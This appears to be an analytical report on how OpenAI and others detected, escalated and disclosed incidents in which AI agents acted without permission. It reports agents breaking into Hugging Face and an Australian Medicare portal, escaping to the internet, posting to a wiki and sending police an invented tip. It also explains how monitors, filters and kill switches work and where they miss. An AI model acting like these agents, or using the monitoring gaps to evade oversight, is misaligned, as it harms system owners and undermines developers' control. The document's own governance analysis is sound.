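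Time pressure is more plausible here than in May or June. Researchers across the company needed the package service, and each hour without it delayed their work. Staff who had just rebuilt it would have felt pressure to get everything running again. But OpenAI mentions no deadline for the hacking tests, and it did not intend to release the research model that later led the attack, so a launch date can hardly have made that model's tests urgent.

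It was also unclear who was responsible for the restart, because in August OpenAI was still deciding who could approve one. If the leaders of incident response approved it, they did so without knowing about the board. If the researchers who ran the tests approved it, they may have relied on the security team's assurance that the service was fixed. Either way, an extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to ask the May team or the June responders what they had seen.

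### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Before the breach, the company had used this monitoring mainly on employees' coding agents and much less on research. OpenAI claims the system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

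The claim comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has confirmed it. It is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the system in the claim benefited from that work, its result on the Hugging Face incident may overstate how well it would detect new incidents. A better test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitor, and would report how many false alarms it raises.

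An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI had one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the test went on. How much a day's notice helps depends on what the person who receives it is expected to do, which is why the company paired the new monitoring with a rule for pausing work.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

The three outside investigators hardly dealt with the staff's decisions. OpenAI formally asked them to look only at events between 26 June and 13 July, according to METR and Redwood, and virtually all the transcripts those two reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the shorter window of 7 to 13 July.

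OpenAI's reason for starting on 26 June was that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. The investigators were not asked to check this. The date is a sensible starting point for a technical history of the attack, but it excludes the observation in late May, which was the best opportunity to act before the new model began training.

The advice of 27 June and the restart both fall within the formal window, so the dates alone do not explain their absence. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, whether they concealed what they did, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. None covered what employees knew or decided. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned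 repairs.

The two organisations had good reason to concentrate on the agents. They specialise in how models behave, they had six days on site, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly to understand the agents' behaviour and the data. To reconstruct who told whom about an alert, they would have needed other interviews, internal messages and incident records.

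The investigators also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgements in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Companies have less to fear from such an investigation if they can choose its questions, but the public then learns little about the people who ran the tests.

OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of the company's own inquiry, but does not say whether those findings covered the staff's decisions. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. By then, 15 state attorneys general had asked it to preserve its documents and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, so state officials may get the records before that review is finished. The incident record for 27 June, if one survives, should show what the on-call staff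 wrote down and who received it.

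## When to tell the people affected and the authorities

A developer has to decide when to tell outsiders that its system has broken into their computers or that one of its users seems dangerous. Warning them at once gives them more time to act, but the warning may be wrong because the developer still knows little. If it waits until its staff understand what happened, the warning will probably be more accurate, but the recipients remain exposed in the meantime.

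A company that sends an early warning can still send a fuller report later, so waiting only makes the first message more accurate. Suppose that waiting ten days would cut the chance of a serious mistake in that message from 30% to 10%, and that such a mistake would harm the recipient as much as five days of exposure. Waiting would then prevent harm equal to one day of exposure, on average, while leaving the recipient exposed for ten more days.

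Deadlines can make decisions worse by leaving too little time to investigate. But when a company has no deadline for warning outsiders, it can keep investigating while others bear the risk, as happened in Australia in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. The table draws mainly on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

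| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing old tests and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
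| 15 September | They confirm that the security flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard about it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. He was more worried that the agent had broken in without being asked.

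Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports the Australian complaint that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. That delay combines two failures. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, which is a failure of monitoring. For at least 29 more days its security team knew and did not tell Australia. A deadline to report what it knew would have shortened only the second period, because only then was OpenAI making a decision about notice.

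The delay seems to have done little direct harm, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in August. It knew of a flaw in a government agency's server that the agency had not found. If there was a 0.5% chance each day that somebody else would exploit the flaw, the chance over 29 days was about 13.5%. The true rate is unknown, but the agency could do nothing to reduce the risk until OpenAI told it about the flaw.

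### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also said OpenAI was still "trying to come up with a standard to apply" as it learned of this breach and those of three other government websites (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

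The extra weeks did not give Australia a full account, though the wish for more facts is understandable. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that officials had no clear picture of what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI*. OpenAI's first message may also have been inaccurate despite the wait. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, which relays another website's report, lists credentials among the data the agent retrieved. A month of checking does not guarantee accuracy, though this report is only weak evidence that OpenAI made a mistake.

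Kwon's second reason applies better to the incidents as a whole than to this one. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and a common standard would help it treat them consistently. But it did not need that standard before telling one agency that its server had a security hole.

The email suggests that staff were treating the breach as a technical matter. They described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Researchers normally report flaws this way, but the sender's own agent had already used this flaw to enter a foreign government's system, and ministers would want to know that. Some of OpenAI's researchers may have made a similar mistake in May, if they took the agents' message board for an ordinary training problem.

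Committee members asked Kwon why nobody had called a minister. TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yönelik siber saldırılara verdiği yanıtın yetersiz olduğunu kabul etti* reports his reply that, in hindsight, OpenAI should have done so. He said the lesson was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

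Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This makes OpenAI's delay worse, because nobody else was likely to report the breach. It also means the company volunteered information it could probably have kept to itself.

### Who knew in San Francisco and Canberra

When Altman met Marles in early September, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks or more. Marles said Altman did not mention it. Kwon told the committee that Altman did not know about it at the time, although others in the company did.

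Kwon had an obvious reason to protect his chief executive, but his account fits the way OpenAI sent its notice a few days later, by email to a public inbox. If Altman had known, he or his staff would probably have contacted the government directly. If Kwon is right, the people preparing Altman to meet a deputy prime minister did not find out that the company had broken into that government's systems. They could have found out by asking the security team whether it had any open cases involving Australia.

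The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia has a cybersecurity centre that operates around the clock, but its staff checked the public inbox only once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The following Monday, the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up", and staff began checking whether the flaw was real. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

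The agency's staff faced much the same choice as OpenAI. They could tell ministers about an unconfirmed report or verify it first. Verifying first is sensible for tips from the public, many of which are presumably wrong, but OpenAI was admitting what its own model had done and had offered evidence and a briefing. Staff could have told the minister's office on the first day that the claim was serious and unconfirmed. Albanese had good grounds to criticise OpenAI for its 29-day delay, but his own government took nine more days to inform its most senior people.

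### The Tumbler Ridge account

Warning others about a person is harder than warning the owner of a server. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story in February 2026. Some thought the messages were a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

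OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It said its rules at the time were to refer a user to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its staff had not found such a risk in June.

The strict rule that a threat be imminent seems to have mattered more in this decision than haste or narrow consultation. Neither of those explains it well, since several people looked at the account, some objected, and the leaders heard the objection. The attack came almost eight months after the June debate, so it was not imminent at the time in the ordinary sense of the word. A test of imminence suits a police officer deciding whether to break down a door better than it suits a company that sees only what a user writes and has to decide whether someone better informed should take a look.

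The police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. OpenAI could not have known this, and the police did not know about the messages. As in a hidden profile, each side's information would have looked more serious combined with the other's. Nobody can say whether the police would have prevented the attack if they had known about the messages.

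However, everyone who judges the decision now knows which account belonged to a killer, while OpenAI's staff saw it among many others. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures suggesting that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Most of them are no danger to anyone else, and many people who write about violence are novelists, gamers or teenagers trying to shock.

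Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent messages, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. If a lower threshold leads the reviewers to refer the 500 most worrying accounts to the police, including those of four of the five attackers, the police get 125 reports for each attacker identified. That seems reasonable if officers only check each name against their records, but much less so if armed officers go to each address. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect the police to be called.

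In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. It could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of planned violence. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police. OpenAI said it would have referred the attacker's first account under the new rules. It had also discovered a second account that the attacker opened despite the ban. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

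The new criteria are probably better, but a single terrible case can't show where the threshold should be. Setting it would require figures on how many users OpenAI refers and how often the police find a real threat. Kwon's lesson from Australia applies only partly to the Tumbler Ridge case. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew that the breach had happened and was telling the victim about it, whereas in Tumbler Ridge staff had to predict what a person would do, and a mistaken report could have harmed that person.

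### The deadlines in law

Several rules now limit how long a developer may wait after it learns of an incident. The EU's code of practice has the most detailed timetable. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the code in full.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and national authorities | 2 days |
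| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
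| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's voluntary commitments, September and October 2026 | Its agents breach an outsider's system | The affected party | "Immediately", with regular updates |

In mid-September, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act without permission, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. The promise of immediate notice listed in the table comes from Kwon's October testimony.

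If these legal limits had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had first learned of it on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. The actual email came two weeks after the latest of these dates. A deadline would have improved this decision, because staff could not have delayed the first message until they had more facts or a general standard.

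But a breach of aggregate health statistics probably would not have counted as serious enough. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to officials in the EU, California or New York, who would then have had to tell the Australian government. Requiring developers to report to a regulator does not guarantee that the victim finds out. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would support a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notifying the authorities was currently voluntary. The simplest such duty would require developers to tell the owner of the affected system first.

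Most of these time limits also start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company would have notified Australia "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Orr may have been sincere, since much of the delay could have come before anyone at Anthropic noticed, but a victim waits just as long either way. Lawmakers could require companies to search agents' records regularly and report what they find promptly.

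### Misbehaviour without measurable harm

OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki in 2026. Reuters reported that the company's leaders learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The company said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already described, and had handled the breach under its usual procedure for security incidents.

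OpenAI said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed one, the EU code, but concedes that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Nobody died or lost anything valuable, and filling an abandoned wiki with messages is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53 has the same gap. Gomez and colleagues explain that even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They found one kind of incident that counts without confirmed harm, which is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. The wiki posts would qualify only if someone could show that the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

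Lawmakers have good reason to define incidents by harm, because officials can count deaths and damages, while "misalignment" covers everything from an escaped agent to a chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer. But harmless behaviour may be the only early warning. The agents' message board inside OpenAI had not visibly hurt anyone in May, six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A regulator who heard only about confirmed harm would have learned of the agents' behaviour too late to do much about it.

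Gomez and colleagues designed a set of reporting criteria to cover such cases and tested it on ten documented incidents, then changed their details to see when the result would differ. Under the criteria, a developer's loss of control over a model triggers the highest level of response even if no harm has followed. The researchers borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Incidents with a common cause are assessed together, and a near miss can lead to a lower-level alert. The wiki would probably have led to at least an alert under these criteria. The test is limited because the researchers chose the cases and applied their own criteria, which are meant for deciding when other countries need to know.

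A duty to tell the affected party would also avoid some of the argument over how to classify an episode. The wiki presumably had an owner, who was left with 18,000 unwanted posts. OpenAI could have written to that person without first deciding whether the episode was a security incident or a research finding.

### The price of fast notice

A hurried warning can contain serious errors. An agency might shut down a service people depend on because a company overstated a breach, or leave it running because the company understated one. Later corrections can make the company look careless or dishonest. OpenAI disclosed another incident, at the national parks service of New South Wales, only the week before Kwon's hearing.

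Careful wording reduces this drawback. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Listeners could tell that the statement might change. A developer's first notice could likewise separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, and give a date for the next update.

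A company can also warn the victim privately well before it tells the public. Announcing an unrepaired flaw may help other attackers. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A short delay in telling the public is therefore easier to defend than any delay in telling Services Australia.

The volume of reports could become a bigger problem than their accuracy. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs and cost more than $500,000 a day in the autumn. If one run in a million involved an unauthorised action, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Services Australia took a day and a half to open one important email. An office that received thousands of reports about agents taking harmless shortcuts could easily miss the one about a message board.

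European financial regulation requires banks and other firms to report a computer failure if it passes set limits, such as affecting more than 10% of users or lasting over 24 hours, and to combine failures that have the same cause. AI developers could similarly report a few kinds of dangerous event immediately, such as an agent entering an outsider's system, and summarise lesser misbehaviour every month or quarter. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for unusual changes in how often a known problem occurs, which would first require developers to agree on how to count it.

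Of the reasons a developer might not disclose a breach, the risk of punishment is the hardest to deal with. Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Charges might be justified, and the threat of them would encourage developers to contain their agents. But if the victim would probably never discover the breach, a company that expects prosecution has a strong reason to say nothing. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, so that pilots and airlines keep reporting them. That approach would be too lenient for a developer that ignored repeated warnings. A law could instead reduce the penalty for an accidental breach if the company told the victim within a few days, and set a much heavier penalty for concealing one.

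## Escalation rules that pause work by default

Rules about telling outsiders of a problem have no effect until somebody inside the company recognises it and passes it on. An escalation rule states which signals staff must pass on, to whom and how fast. It can also set a default action that takes effect if nobody decides in time. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June, continuing was the default. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that makes pausing the default for its most serious alerts.

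### The parts of an escalation rule

Toyota's factories have used a similar rule for decades. As Liker explains in *The Toyota Way* (2004), a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops unless the leader has cancelled the alarm. Nobody has to order the stop, and the worker doesn't have to prove that the fault is serious.

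Toyota's rule has a trigger, a person who gets the alert, a time limit and a default action. An AI developer also needs severity levels, because its monitors may flag anything from a model that cheats on a maths problem to one that breaks into a server. It must also decide who can stop work before the time limit is up and who can restart it. Deciding when to restart is harder than in a car factory, because staff may take weeks to find out why a model misbehaved.

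### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced its rule on 18 August 2026 and gave more detail in its report on the Hugging Face breach. Automated monitors examine what models write and do. When they flag something worrying, a system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most serious alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

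Much of the rest was still a plan in August.

| Part of the rule | In force in August 2026 | Planned in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate |
| Severity level | Separate treatment for the gravest alerts | Defined levels, each with a set response |
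| Who gets the alert | Security and research staff, at any hour for the gravest alerts | A list of teams that must take part |
| Time limit | 30 minutes for notice, as a goal, and 30 minutes to establish a false alarm | A short limit for answering a page |
| Default action | Staff pause the activity | Software ends the evaluation if nobody answers |
| Who may stop work | Responders who receive the page | Clearer rights over stopping work and isolating systems |
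| Who may restart it | Not settled | Clearer rights over approving a restart |

The word "conclusively" places a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas at Thiokol that burden fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. "Expects" is weaker, and OpenAI did not explain what happens if the research team is satisfied but the security team is not.

The two half-hours can also add up, so a model could carry on for an hour after a monitor spots it, on top of the time the monitor took to do so. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart on its most advanced reinforcement learning and on its employees' use of Codex. If OpenAI meets all three limits, the longest delay should be about an hour and a half. In July, responders took about five and a half hours from the alert to the first stop.

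### The September failure and the new stop system

The rule was a month old when staff took hours to stop the run that reached the internet on 20 September. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If OpenAI counted this as one of the most serious alerts, staff should have paused the run within about 50 minutes of the escape, about two hours sooner than they did.

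OpenAI traced the staff's "confusion" to the failure of the automatic stop, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Some staff may have taken that failure as a sign that the run was allowed to continue. An automatic stop can make people less likely to stop a run themselves, because they wait for the machine to do it. A rule could require responders to stop a run by hand if the automatic stop has not worked within, say, five minutes.

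On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research job that uses a model's output. Each job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system can give that order itself. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this default refusal already applied to frontier research and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

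CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. Control Room would have saved little time in September if the reviewer had still been unsure whether to give the order. A change that OpenAI described on 18 November addresses that problem more directly. Work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For that trigger, at least, the planned automatic stop is now in effect, and it does not depend on anyone answering a page.

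Control Room may also affect restarts. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already argued in September that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The safety-case requirement would restrain restarts only if an alert suspended the safety case as well as the job. Otherwise staff could start a new job under a safety case that the alert had just disproved. When signs of trouble are less urgent, people still weigh the evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, says misalignment flags inform decisions about whether to continue or modify a run.

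### What other developers have published

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having internal procedures for several emergencies, including a pause in training and a security breach involving model weights, and to rehearsing them in exercises. OpenAI had given such exercises lower priority by 2025. Anthropic's policy set no time limit or default action, so outsiders could not tell whether an engineer unsure about a 3 a.m. alert should stop the work. Anthropic may have had more detailed internal rules, and its staff did halt some cyber evaluations and training environments in the summer of 2026.

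xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 put the burden of proof on the other side. The company could temporarily shut a system down if it determined that leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Somebody therefore had to establish the danger before a shutdown, whereas OpenAI's responders have to establish a false alarm before they can carry on. When the evidence is unclear after half an hour, these rules lead to opposite results.

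### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss from carrying on if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

This condition for stopping counts the downside of a pause only when the pause turns out to be unnecessary, whereas the earlier one counted it whether or not the alert was real. The two conditions are nearly equivalent when *L* is much larger than *C*.

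The following numbers are invented. A needless pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and carrying on through a real incident causes $10 million of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real incident is above about 0.5%. Suppose responders get 60 severe alerts a month and one in 100 is real. Within half an hour, they can rule out 70% of the false alarms, and they never dismiss a real incident.

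That leaves about 18 needless pauses a month, or 30 for every real incident. They cost about $0.9 million a month, while the justified pauses prevent $6 million of harm, so the rule pays for itself even though most people in the company would call this a bad record. An alert that is still unresolved after half an hour has a 3.3% chance of being real, well above the threshold. The rule would cost more than it saves only if a real incident caused less than about $1.5 million of harm.

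On the same numbers, pausing at every alert without the half-hour check would cause about 59 needless pauses a month instead of 18 and cost an extra $2.1 million. Checking first is therefore better unless the delay adds more than about $3.5 million of harm to each real incident. An agent that has reached the internet might do that much damage in half an hour, which is a good reason to stop such a run at once and investigate afterwards.

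The default matters only when no well-informed person decides in time, either because nobody answers or because the people who answer can't agree. It mattered at the retailer Target in 2013, when criminals stole 40 million payment card numbers from its systems. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* that Target's security software had raised the alarm early and could have deleted the malware automatically, but its security team had switched that function off. Target said its staff had looked at the alert and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Security teams often switch off such functions because a false alarm could interrupt the business, so Target's choice may have looked reasonable at the time.

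### Alarm fatigue

People start to ignore alarms if most of them are false. Hospitals have measured this better than AI developers have. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Staff heard 187 alarms per bed each day. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

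Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that only about 13% of alarms in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward, needed any action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had met more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. The study could not show that the earlier alarms caused the delay, because nurses with many alarms may have been busier. A delay caused by busyness would still be a problem for a patient, or for a developer whose responders are busy with other pages.

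False alarms are also a problem in computer security, but the analysts surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most of theirs to unusual activity that was real but had a harmless explanation, such as a colleague running a scan. Responders at an AI developer will often hear that sort of explanation, since staff deliberately set models to attack things, as they had before the alert of 27 June.

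OpenAI checks each case in stages to try to keep false alarms from reaching people. NDTV Profit reports that the first stage looks for patterns in a model's internal activity and deliberately accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real problems. Another model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigative agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. Only cases that pass every stage go to a person. This is sensible, but each stage can also discard a real warning. If three stages each pass on 95% of the real problems they receive, about 14% of real problems never reach a person.

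The number of pages per responder and the share of those pages that turn out to be real would show whether the filters work. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how often its responders are paged.

### Other ways the rule can fail

Staff can avoid a pause by giving an alert a lower severity level, or by declaring it false just before the half-hour ends. Time limits often produce this behaviour. English hospitals once had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (Locker and Mason, 2005) found that an unusually large number of patients left in the last 20 minutes before the limit. Some of this was useful because the deadline made staff finish,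 but some patients may just have been moved to another ward to stop the clock.

A developer could check its own records for a similar bunching of "false alarm" verdicts around the 29th minute, and have someone outside the team re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts. A manager who looked only at the number of pauses could mistake missed incidents for improvement. In the invented example, suppose tired responders begin to dismiss 95% of false alarms but also half the real ones. Needless pauses fall from 18 a month to three, which saves about $0.7 million, but the missed incidents cause $3 million of harm.

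A rule also works only if someone is watching for the behaviour that triggers it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not running in the evaluations where the July breach began. By the end of October, it was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Because its first-stage checks may not recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, it also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to a model-based review. This sample catches common misbehaviour more reliably than rare misbehaviour. If a new trick appears in 100 pieces of cleared activity, the chance that at least one is sampled is over 99%, but if it appears in five, the chance is only 23%. Activity from the most advanced training runs goes straight to the model-based review, so it doesn't depend on this sample.

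OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also describes tests with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming. Audits are the most likely of these to reveal behaviour no one has thought of, because staff choose recorded and simulated cases from what they already know or can imagine. A replay of the July breach produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, in line with OpenAI's earlier claim of more than a day's warning. With that much warning, even the slow response in September would have been fast enough. For that kind of incident, making sure that somebody stops the agents matters more than stopping them a few minutes sooner.

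Responders may also fear the consequences of a needless pause, particularly if it interrupts an expensive run before a launch. A default helps by letting them say they followed the rule, but it helps much less if managers later ask them to account for every false alarm. Edmondson (1996) compared nursing teams in two hospitals and found more recorded medication errors on teams where nurses felt free to discuss mistakes, probably because those nurses reported more of their errors. By the same logic, a developer whose responders never pause anything needlessly should worry that they are too reluctant to pause.

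### Staff who object

Automated monitors can miss what a person notices, and a responder may dismiss a colleague's concern. In August, OpenAI planned for its escalation process to cover problems detected by employees as well as by software. It has a separate written policy for disagreements that need more than paging the on-call team.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally updates the person who made it within 30 days. A safety concern can be about an unsafe model, weak safeguards or failure to follow the *Preparedness Framework*. Staff should normally raise it with colleagues first, but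 they can take it to the compliance team at any time or use a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

The compliance team then asks experts whether "the right decision makers" have decided, or are deciding, with enough information. This is a good question because it targets the failure that left OpenAI's incident leaders unaware of the agents' message board. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But the policy states that the process is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for safety concerns. An employee who believes that a dangerous launch is two days away might not get an answer before it happens.

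The policy also does not pause the work during the review. An automatic pause after every objection would let any employee stop any launch, so OpenAI has reason to be careful. It could still require an answer before the disputed decision takes effect, or let the compliance team ask for a short delay.

Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy let staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer were to go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. In May 2024, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the terms.

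California's SB 53 now prohibits large developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Other employees, such as product engineers, may have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. OpenAI's process for misconduct reports roughly matches that timetable, but for safety concerns the company promises only to say when the review has ended. It may treat reports covered by the law differently.

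OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Going to the press is riskier. According to the policy, the law in the EU may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no action in time, the public is in imminent danger, or a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation.

There is little public evidence that employees use the formal channels. In the best-known cases, they went directly to directors or company leaders instead. After a board meeting, one employee told a director about the unapproved test in India, and employees worried about the Tumbler Ridge account took their concerns to OpenAI's leaders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company gave him a warning after he sent directors a memo about weak security, and later dismissed him. OpenAI said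 it did not dismiss him because of his concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for anonymous channels and protection from retaliation. These cases are a biased sample, because concerns that companies settle internally seldom become public.

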